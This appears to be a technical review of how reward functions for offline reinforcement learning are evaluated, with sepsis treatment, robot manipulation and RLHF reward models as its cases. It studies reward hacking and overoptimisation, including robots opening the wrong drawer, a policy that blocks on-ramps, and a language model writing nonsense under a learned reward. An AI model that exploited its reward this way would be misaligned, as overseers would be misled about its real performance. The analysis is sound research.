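Even 32% leaves most of the effect on mortality unexplained, and it may be too high. The trials were small, with a median of 64 patients. If one group has sicker patients by chance, it will tend to have both worse SOFA scores and more deaths, whatever the treatment does. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such chance differences can create a strong relationship between short-term and long-term effects where none exists. According to *The SOFA score*, the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in organ-dysfunction scores as an endpoint in exploratory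 sepsis trials, which seems appropriate for evidence of this strength.

The difference between level and change mattered for a reward by Raghu and colleagues, which Riachi and colleagues describe as penalising high SOFA scores as well as increases. The learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. The penalty on high scores lowered the rewards that followed aggressive treatment, and the records had no comparable untreated patients to correct the error. Such patients were also missing from the records for the policies of Gottesman and colleagues.

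Another weakness of SOFA as a reward is that it partly measures treatment. In the original scoring system, a patient with low blood pressure gets 1 point for circulation if they are not on vasopressors, but 3 or 4 if they are on noradrenaline, a common vasopressor. Withholding the drug can therefore improve the score immediately while the patient gets worse.

### Predicted mortality

A predicted risk of death combines many measurements and seems closer to the true outcome than any one of them. Peng and colleagues used the fall in this risk as their reward, in effect rewarding improvement in a surrogate index. But a model trained on hospital records predicts patients' outcomes under the care clinicians went on to give them.

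Suppose 60% of patients with dangerously low blood pressure would die without vasopressors and 20% with them. If clinicians treat 95% of these patients, the records show a death rate of 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 60, or 22%. A model trained on the records will therefore assign these patients a 22% risk of death, even under a policy that never gives vasopressors, where 60% would die. Under the log-odds reward, a policy loses 0.93 points when a patient moves into this state from one with a 10% risk. It would lose 2.60 points if the reward used the risk that the policy actually creates. The model's risk estimate for a dangerous state falls as clinicians get better at rescuing patients from it.

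Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, state the assumption that would make such predictions valid for a new policy π:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t \,\Big|\, \tau_{0:h}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t \,\Big|\, \tau_{0:h}\Big]$$

Here τ₀:ₕ is what happened to the patient up to step h, r is the reward, and π_b is the clinicians' policy. Two patients with the same history up to step h must have the same prospects, whether treatment then follows the new policy or the clinicians' policy. Nam and colleagues call this "soft surrogacy". Standard surrogacy requires this for every possible policy, which they consider unrealistic in most reinforcement learning problems.

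The weaker version is plausible if the new policy differs from the clinicians' mainly in the first few days. In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, Nam and colleagues could use it to predict whether a new policy would beat the old one from only the first tenth of the treatment period. But they had to run the new policy for that first tenth, which researchers comparing rewards offline can't do.

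### Treatment burden

A penalty for treatment is different because the dose is the treatment itself, not a surrogate for survival. The dose's correlation with survival in the records mostly reflects which patients needed more care, as in the example of the two doses. The dose penalty in medR's competence score has the same problem.

There are still good reasons to include a penalty. Drugs have side effects, ventilation is unpleasant, and Riachi and colleagues point out that a reward based only on survival cannot express aims such as shorter stays or lower costs. These are aims in their own right, so the size of the penalty should depend on how much burden people would accept for a given gain in survival, which can't be determined from a correlation with survival. If the penalty is instead a stand-in for harm to the patient, such as fluid overload, it needs the same trial evidence as any other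 surrogate.

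## Why a reward that scores well on recorded data can still train a bad policy

Offline scores such as correlation and AUROC average over recorded behaviour. Training pushes the policy toward whatever behaviour the reward rates highest, which may be rare in the records or missing from them. Suppose 500 of 1,000 past patients survived. A candidate reward gives its highest returns to ten patients who received an unusual drug and died, and ranks every survivor above the other 490 patients who died. Its AUROC is 490/500, or 0.98, but a policy that maximises this reward will give everyone the drug.

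This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. When a policy earns a high reward while doing badly on the true objective, it is usually called *reward hacking*. *Overoptimisation* means that the true objective declines as training on the reward continues. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) mentions a catalogue of examples that Krakovna compiled in 2018, and work from 2020 in which a language model trained too hard on a learned reward wrote nonsense. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more effectively.

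### When a correlation breaks down

Papers on reward hacking often use "proxy" to mean the imperfect reward function itself, which corresponds to a candidate reward in this report, not to a proxy metric. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a reward *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. Almost no imperfect reward meets this standard.

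Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. It starts from a *base policy*, such as current practice. A reasonable candidate reward must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The candidate is *hackable* if a policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy. With clinicians as the base policy, medR's survival score tests something close to the correlation condition, but it compares whole stays rather than single steps and does not test whether the reward is hackable.

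In each of five simulated tasks, the candidate reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on it made the true reward much lower. The table shows the true reward in each case, where higher is better. For the last column, training included a penalty for visiting states and actions that are unusual under the base policy.

| Task | Candidate reward | Base policy | Trained on candidate | Trained with penalty |
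|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | stresses the price of insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | a small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | adds a bonus for standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In the traffic task, higher average speed correlates with shorter journey times as long as people drive normally. The trained policy blocked the on-ramps with its self-driving cars, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently, so the data behind the correlation contained almost no such cases.

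Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how much a correlation can guarantee:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{cand}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The two Δs are the new policy's gains over the base policy in average discounted reward per step, one under the true reward and the other under the candidate. Each gain is in standard deviations of its reward, and r is the correlation between the two rewards, both computed under the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from the base policy's. It is the ratio of how often the new policy reaches each state and action to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's states and actions, minus one. If a policy keeps to half of what clinicians did and does it twice as often, χ² is 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the candidate's reward must then rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations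 before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. If the new policy gives a treatment that no clinician gave, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing, however strong the correlation.

### A reward that favours withholding treatment

Sometimes the formula of a reward is enough to reveal what training will favour. medR's reward consists of a shaping term and a treatment cost, with no other reward underneath. Adding up the discounted rewards over a stay of T steps, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁,1) − Φ(s₀,0), the next contributes γ²Φ(s₂,2) − γΦ(s₁,1), and so on. Everything between the two ends cancels:

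$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T,T) - \Phi(s_0,0) - \lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t C(a_t)$$

The policy can't affect the patient's condition on arrival, Φ(s₀,0), so two policies can differ only in the final health score and the cost of treatment. Ordinary shaping would also keep the original reward, which defines success.

Xu and colleagues derive the same sum in an appendix, but they leave out the time decay δ, which shrinks the potential as the stay goes on. They do not point out that if the decay is included and takes the final health score to zero, only the cost term is left, and the best policy is the one that treats least.

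Their sample rewards for sepsis and ventilation halve the potential every 48 hours, and they set γ to 0.99. With one-hour steps, this is the most that a perfect final health score can add to the return:

| Length of stay | Time decay | Discount | Largest possible contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 72 hours | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 14 days | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.0003 |

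The sepsis stays last up to 72 hours, so the final score retains a little weight. But in the published sepsis code, physiology accounts for only a third of the potential, which reduces its largest contribution to about 0.06. One hour on the lowest dose of either drug at the start of the stay incurs a penalty of 0.0625, which even a complete recovery by hour 72 does not offset. Patients in the ventilation data could spend up to 14 days on the machine, and for the longest stays the final score has almost no weight.

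The decay does not by itself give early stabilisation a higher total reward, although Xu and colleagues argue that it means the agent is "mathematically forced to achieve stabilization targets early in the episode". A patient who stabilises at hour 6 and remains stable until hour 72 has the same final score as one who stabilises at hour 71, because the shrinking potential cancels the large reward from hour 6 over the following hours. Early recovery increases the return only if it shortens the stay or reduces the treatment needed. The discount even favours delay, because a dose at hour 71 incurs about half the penalty of the same dose at hour 0. If both would leave the patient in the same final condition, the later dose gives the higher return.

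Ending the stay sooner preserves more of the final score, even when the stay ends in death, because the published code has no term for death. If a patient dies at hour 10 and the last readings give an undecayed potential of 0.3, the final term is 0.78 × 0.3, or 0.23. That is more than the 0.17 for a patient who reaches a perfect score at hour 72. Setting the potential to zero at death would fix this particular fault.

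The survival score might not reflect any of this, because recorded patients who needed little treatment tended to survive. Xu and colleagues also do not say whether they discount the returns they correlate with survival. If they don't discount them, the score is based on a different quantity from the one that training maximises. The shaping terms then no longer cancel completely, and 1% of every intermediate health score is subtracted from the return.

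### Learners that stay close to the records

One objection is that nobody would maximise such a reward without constraints. For sepsis and ventilation, Xu and colleagues trained their policies with Batch-Constrained Q-learning, which considers only actions resembling those that clinicians took in similar states. A policy trained this way cannot stop treating the kinds of patients whom clinicians always treated.

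There is good evidence that such constraints can make up for a bad reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on standard robotics datasets with five offline algorithms. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or negated true rewards. Many of the resulting policies did well, and some beat policies trained on the true reward.

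An agent trained offline can behave well even with a wrong reward, possibly because of two factors that work together. Offline algorithms are often *pessimistic*, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences the data do not cover, so the agent has an incentive to stay within the recorded behaviour over the long run. The data may also have a favourable bias. For example, the recording of a simulated hopping robot ends when it falls, so the longest recordings are usually the best ones. An agent that avoids the unrecorded states after a fall learns to stay upright, whatever the reward.

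The protection disappears when the data lack this bias. Every recorded attempt by HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lasts 1,000 steps, and wrong rewards there produced policies that were mostly no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did worse on datasets collected from several policies, because a policy could stay within the data in many ways and only some were good. Hospital records are more like these datasets. They contain the habits of many clinicians and many hours in which patients received no vasopressors, and a stay may end early because the patient recovered or died.

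The trained medR policies agreed with clinicians' vasopressor doses in 76.5% of steps. This figure cannot rule out undertreatment, because a policy that never gave vasopressors would agree in every hour when the clinicians gave none.

Even when the constraint works, it makes rewards harder to compare. If a policy would have done just as well with all rewards set to zero, its success is not evidence that the reward it was trained on is good. Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control, and studies that compare candidate rewards by their trained policies could do the same.

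Keeping a policy's actions close to clinicians' at each step may also be too weak a constraint. In the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy whose doses were only slightly lower than the base policy's, but over time the reductions took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the doses gave true rewards of −74,800 or −73,400, depending on how they measured the difference, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. Penalising differences in both the doses and the states patients reached gave −47,600. Researchers can observe the states a new policy reaches in a simulator, but with hospital records they have to estimate them, with all the difficulties of off-policy evaluation.

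### Success and failure rising together

A faulty reward may be hard to notice even after training. Luo and colleagues studied Robometer, a model that takes eight frames of a robot's attempt and estimates the probability that the robot followed the instruction. In their main task, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. They counted an attempt as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot did not complete the task but pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm.

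The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it further on different rewards, using 5,040 attempts per run. For the control, the reward was how far the middle drawer was open, as recorded by the simulator. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
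|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Actual opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that Robometer worked. The control used the same task and training procedure, so the extra wrong-object failures came from the reward. Both sets of policies ended up about equally far from the initial policy, so distance alone would not have distinguished good training from bad.

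The problem also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the actual opening. Success rose under both rewards, to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the actual opening.

### How a high AUROC hid the problem

Robometer had also passed the usual offline test. Its AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was 0.850 for separating successes from failures, but only 0.539, barely better than chance, for separating successes from wrong-object failures.

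Both figures can be true because an overall AUROC is a weighted average over the kinds of failure:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Of the initial policy's 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, so λ is 0.17. Robometer separated the other 352 failures, in most of which the robot made little progress, from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.85. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, it would still have been 0.76.

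Medical researchers call this problem *hidden stratification*, where a good average conceals bad results on an important subgroup. An AUROC for survival could conceal the same problem. If most of the patients who died were plainly dying from the start, a reward can score well by separating them from survivors, yet fail on the smaller group who died because they received too little treatment.

Robometer's scores reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When the researchers rescored recorded attempts with the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle one still scored higher.

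### Which behaviour will training amplify?

Many training methods balance reward against distance from an initial policy π₀. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where τ is a whole attempt, r is its reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one. Setting the derivative for each attempt to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

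$$r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} = \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

The best policy therefore *tilts* the old distribution towards attempts with a high reward. When β is large, e^{r/β} is approximately 1 + r/β, and the probability of any class of outcome c becomes

$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

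where r̄_c is the average reward for that outcome and r̄ is the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. It does not have to score higher than success.

The initial drawer policy shows what this means. The last column applies the approximation with β = 1.

| Outcome | Share before | Average Robometer score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
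| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 22.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 18.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 59.1% |
| All | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both increase, replacing attempts that made no progress. With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues restricted the policy to choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise and optimised it hard on Robometer. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4. This is the older pattern of overoptimisation, which a falling success rate would reveal.

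Across 26 of these restricted experiments, the changes in wrong-object failures predicted by the tilt had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. The predictions matched less closely when training could alter the whole policy. For the drawer policy trained on Robometer, the tilt predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, but they rose by 10.2. The tilt only reweights old attempts, so it cannot account for behaviour that the initial policy never produced.

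### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a four-step check:

1. Run the initial policy once on a set of test attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check took 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run took 5,040. The hard part is deciding what a failure competes with. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a wooden block beside a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and the right comparison was with successful stacks.

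The check covered nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. The "warm start" is a drawer policy with some earlier training on learned rewards.

| Setting | Reward | Wrong-object score | Competing score | Predicted to rise? | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 14% → 25% |
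| Drawer, warm start | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer | re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target in first position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in second position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, two decoy colours | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target in first position | re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 20% → 0% |

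All nine predictions held. The small rise to 16% was no larger than under the control reward. The researchers made seven predictions before training and the other two, for Robometer on the two drawer policies, afterwards. The stacking results are the most impressive, because just moving the target to the other position turned a large increase into complete elimination.

Still, the nine cases come from only two tasks, and the result depends on choosing the right comparison. Comparing decoy stacks with all attempts would have flagged both of the Robometer settings in which decoy stacks disappeared, because the averages over all attempts there were 0.34 and 0.30, below the decoy stacks' 0.52 and 0.45. Users of the check therefore need to know something about how their policy makes its choices.

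### Repairing the reward

Training more gently does not solve the problem. Under Robometer, wrong-object failures had already risen 0.7 points from the warm start after a quarter of the training, and the increase reached 3.8 points by the end.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the frames that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back where it started and rendered the frames again. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have achieved nothing. Training on the resulting reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as training on the drawer's actual opening. In the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, 10.8% of trials were wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer.

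Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm, failed badly in the drawer task. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer more than 1 mm, and training on the rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

### Using the check on recorded data

The check requires attempts by the policy that training will start from, and recorded data may not include any. Robotics datasets often come from older policies or human operators. Hospital data is somewhat better suited to the check, because an offline learner that stays close to clinical practice effectively starts from the clinicians' policy, and the data already includes patient stays managed under that policy.

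The tilt rule still cannot be applied directly to those stays. It assumes that a policy can choose among whole trajectories, but a treatment policy cannot choose how ill patients are when they arrive. The comparison in step 4 therefore has to be made among stays of patients who arrived in a similar condition.

The check also needs labels for the failure, so somebody must first suspect that failure. On the physical robot, people can label the failure by watching videos. With a reward like medR's, the natural failure to suspect is undertreatment. Clinicians could label a sample of septic shock stays as adequately treated or undertreated, and researchers could then compare the average returns of similar patients in the two groups. Undertreated patients could easily have the higher average return, because the penalty for treatment in the published sepsis reward can outweigh any gain in health.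 The check would then flag the reward without anyone training a policy.

Such labels are harder to obtain than survival outcomes because someone has to review the care in each stay. If clinicians never made a particular mistake, no recorded stay can show how the reward would score it. The tilt multiplies the frequency of past behaviour, so it predicts that behaviour absent from the records will stay absent, even though a policy that departs from the records might adopt it.

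## How well offline scores have predicted the results of training

Researchers test an offline score directly by computing it for several candidate rewards, training a policy on each, and checking whether the better-scoring rewards produced the better policies. Each data point requires a training run, so most of these tests cover fewer than 20 rewards and their correlations have wide margins of error. The tests come from robotics, simulated control and language modelling. Medicine has no comparable tests because researchers cannot try the resulting policies on patients.

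### Robot rewards

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared five versions of Robometer, the reward model that gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer. One was the published model, and the other four were trained further on failed attempts from different sources: movements that an operator guided by hand, the robot's own attempts, videos of people doing the task, and simulations. They used each version to train a policy on three tasks, for 15 pairs of reward model and task. Their training method, DSRL, keeps the original policy fixed and learns to choose the noise from which that policy generates actions, which would otherwise be random.

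The offline scores were Kendall's tau and AUROC on the 250 graded attempts. Across the 15 pairs, the correlation with the success rate was 0.40 (p = 0.139) for tau and 0.24 (p = 0.391) for AUROC. Neither is statistically significant, but with 15 pairs only a correlation above about 0.51 would have been. The 95% intervals run from about −0.14 to 0.76 for tau and from about −0.31 to 0.67 for AUROC, so the scores could be worthless or fairly good as predictors.

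The scores identified the one clearly broken reward. On a cup-stacking task, the published Robometer did badly on both measures. In one recorded attempt, it estimated that the task was half finished before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training on this reward cut the success rate from 45% to 5%. The scores were less useful for choosing between reasonable rewards. On a pouring task, the version trained on simulated failures scored a failed attempt about as highly as the published model did, yet its policy succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for the published model's policy.

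Several features of the study made a strong correlation unlikely. The researchers had used the same 250 attempts to decide how much data to train three of the reward versions on, so those versions had already been selected for high scores and differed less than a random set would. None of the recorded attempts came from the policy they were training. The training reward also included a person's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded, which could partly make up for a poor reward model. With 20 trials per policy, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Pooling three tasks also mixes differences between rewards with differences between tasks, whereas someone choosing a reward needs the right order within one task.

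Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Robo-ValueRL*. They compared three value estimators, which judge from camera images how far a task has progressed. The estimators differed in how many past images they received. The system labelled a recorded action as high quality if the estimated progress rose after it, and the policy then learned from the labelled recordings. The two tasks were inserting a chip into a slot with millimetre precision and taking blocks apart.

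| Past images | Task stages in the right order | Frequency of false drops | Largest drop after an error | Chip success | Block success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 0.073 | 35.2 | 28% | 44% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 0.067 | 41.1 | 46% | 60% |
| 30 | 95.1% | 0.069 | 35.8 | 30% | 42% |

A false drop is a fall in estimated progress during an attempt that is going well. The estimator with five past images was best on four of the study's five measures, including the three in the table, and its policies were best at both tasks. This is encouraging, but with only three estimators, even choosing by a useless measure would identify the winner of both tasks one time in nine. The measures also do not separate the other two estimators, whose order changes with the task. Three estimators are too few to support the claim that reliability "strongly predicts" performance.

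Later results from the same study are mixed. After one round of further training on the robot's own attempts, the five-image estimator beat the one without past images on the chip task, 56% to 40%, but they tied at 70% on the blocks. The labelling rule, whose effect a score for the estimator alone cannot reflect, mattered at least as much. With the same estimator and a more lenient rule that looked further ahead, success fell to 32% on the chip task and rose to 84% on the blocks.

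The results of the two robot studies are broadly compatible. Three estimators are too few to distinguish a moderate correlation from a strong one, and a moderate correlation lies well within the intervals from the 15 pairs. The study designs also favour a stronger correlation in *Robo-ValueRL*. In its first stage, the estimator labels recorded actions much like those used to test it. In the other study, the reward model had to judge new attempts from a policy that was changing in response to its scores.

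### World models and learned rewards in simulation

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, studied world models, which are learned simulators that predict both the next state and the reward. As with reward functions, the problem was to tell from recorded data which learned model would lead to good behaviour. They trained the models on 872 human-piloted episodes of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. A planner used each model to imagine many sequences of 25 actions, took the first action of the sequence with the best predicted result, and then planned again. They saved 100 checkpoints per training run and tested each on 20 landings.

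In some runs, the planner's results improved and then collapsed, even though the model's predictions on held-out recordings kept getting better. Of eight runs that differed only in their random seed, five collapsed. With the same seed and settings, a run collapsed on one type of graphics card, with an average return of −32 over the last ten checkpoints, but not on another, where the average was +158.

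Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for an offline statistic that would reveal the collapse. They took 27 measurements from the models and recorded data and summarised each by its average, final value, largest fall and trend, giving 108 candidates. Across 17 training runs, the strongest correlation between a candidate and the planner's results was 0.82 in absolute value. Because a search through 108 candidates can produce a correlation that strong by chance, they ran a permutation test, which shuffles the results among the runs many times and records the largest correlation each time. The resulting thresholds ranged from 0.755 to 0.882, depending on the comparison, and no candidate passed the one for its comparison. When they tried the best candidate on 12 new runs, its correlations were −0.17 and −0.09.

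The researchers had made this mistake themselves in earlier versions of the paper, which recommended choosing checkpoints by a statistic they had devised, after it showed a correlation of −0.71 with the planner's results in one run. In further runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and they withdrew the claim. They also used 19 runs to set a rule for warning of collapses, then applied it to 13 later runs. It caught two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm.

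They suggest rare events at the end of an episode as the explanation. Lunar Lander gives +100 for coming to rest and −100 for a crash, with smaller rewards along the way. Given a recorded crash, a model predicted a reward of about −80, but when it simulated the same crash 25 steps ahead, it predicted only −7 to −10. The planner therefore relied mainly on the smaller rewards, and statistics averaged over ordinary steps give little information about the events that decide the return. Sepsis rewards that depend mostly on survival have the same structure.

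This is a plausible reason why offline statistics miss something important, but it does not explain why only some runs collapsed. All the models underestimated distant crashes, including those whose planners stayed reliable, and changes in this error did not correspond to the planner's decline. Results on Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target, fit the explanation better. In Reacher, the current observation and action almost completely determine the reward, and none of eight runs collapsed, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

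Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five methods of learning a reward from answers to 60 preference questions, on 12 simulated tasks. They scored the methods offline by the log-likelihood of held-out preferences, which is higher when the reward model gives more probability to the choices the labeller made. The researchers then trained policies on the learned rewards with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm, using five random seeds. The methods differed markedly on the offline score, but averaged over the tasks, their policies performed similarly, about as well as those trained on the true reward or slightly worse. The researchers did not report a correlation coefficient.

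Li and colleagues showed that an offline learner can do well with a useless reward, so similar policies might mean only that the rewards had no effect on training. Zhou and Biyik checked this by also training policies on rewards of zero. Those policies did worse in most tasks, so the learned rewards contributed.

Another possible reason is that likelihood depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose one reward model scores the preferred trajectory 1 point above the other, and a second model gives the same rewards multiplied by three. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first gives the preference a probability of 73% and the second gives it 95%. The second has the better likelihood, although the same policy is optimal under both. Zhou and Biyik normalised the rewards before training, so the policies could not benefit from a difference in scale.

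### Selecting answers and training on them

For language models, a reward model scores a whole answer. Benchmarks usually measure its *accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Developers then use it in one of two ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one, without any training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher, often using the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

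Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested both uses in an artificial setting where they knew the true reward. They trained ten reward models on preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as candidates, which gives 90 pairs. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a candidate achieved:

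$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised for the candidate reward, and π* is the policy optimised for the true reward. If π₀ earns 2, π earns 5 and π* earns 6, the share is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 3/4.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used real benchmark results as the outcome. Its test has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% on those. The researchers used 113 reward models to score 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model. They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO.

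Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human preference as the outcome in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Nine reward models each picked better and worse answers to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to PPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from unnamed models, then cast 12,190 votes.

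| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation with offline score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 (90 pairs) | best-of-N | 0.75 | not calculated |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 (90 pairs) | PPO | 0.61 | not calculated |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |

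The first two correlations are Spearman's rho and the others are Pearson correlations. The 0.72 is calculated from the individual scores that Malik and colleagues published. The usual formula for a confidence interval does not apply to the 90 pairs because they reuse the same ten models. It also gives a somewhat too narrow interval for the 113, because many of them are closely related.

Accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results. One likely reason is that best-of-N changes behaviour much less. With 16 answers to choose from, no answer can become more than 16 times as likely as before, so the reward model scores only answers the original language model would plausibly write. PPO has no such fixed limit, and Wen and colleagues ran it without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

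The best-of-16 result depends on the language model. Malik and colleagues chose a weak one because stronger models got so many answers right that choosing among their answers revealed little about the reward model.

### Where agreement with PPO breaks down

The correlation of 0.72 for PPO gives a misleading picture. The 17 reward models fall into groups with very different results:

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Result after PPO | Best-of-16 result |
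|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the policy, normal training | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Related to the policy, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Unrelated base model or different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 56.4 |

Before PPO, the policy's result was 54.1. The positive correlation comes from the three bad reward models, which the researchers had trained on reversed preferences. Among the other 14, the correlation is −0.72. Among the nine normal models related to the policy, it is −0.26, but their results after PPO are so close together that the order means little. The benchmark could therefore identify a very bad reward model but could not rank the decent ones. The robot study and the first user study of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient found something similar.

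The negative correlation comes from the last group. In three of its five cases, the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose later training differed from the policy's. The other two started from the same model as the policy, but their preference data covered different prompts from those used in PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, gave the best best-of-16 result of all 17, yet PPO with it raised the policy's result only from 54.1 to 54.5. The gap persisted when the researchers changed the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and they found the same pattern with other benchmarks. Reward models slightly favour answers from their own model family, which may partly explain this.

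Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself. This seems sensible for PPO. It also means that a benchmark's ranking of reward models may hold for one policy but not for another. Testing this is slow, because each PPO run took two days on 16 graphics processors, while scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes.

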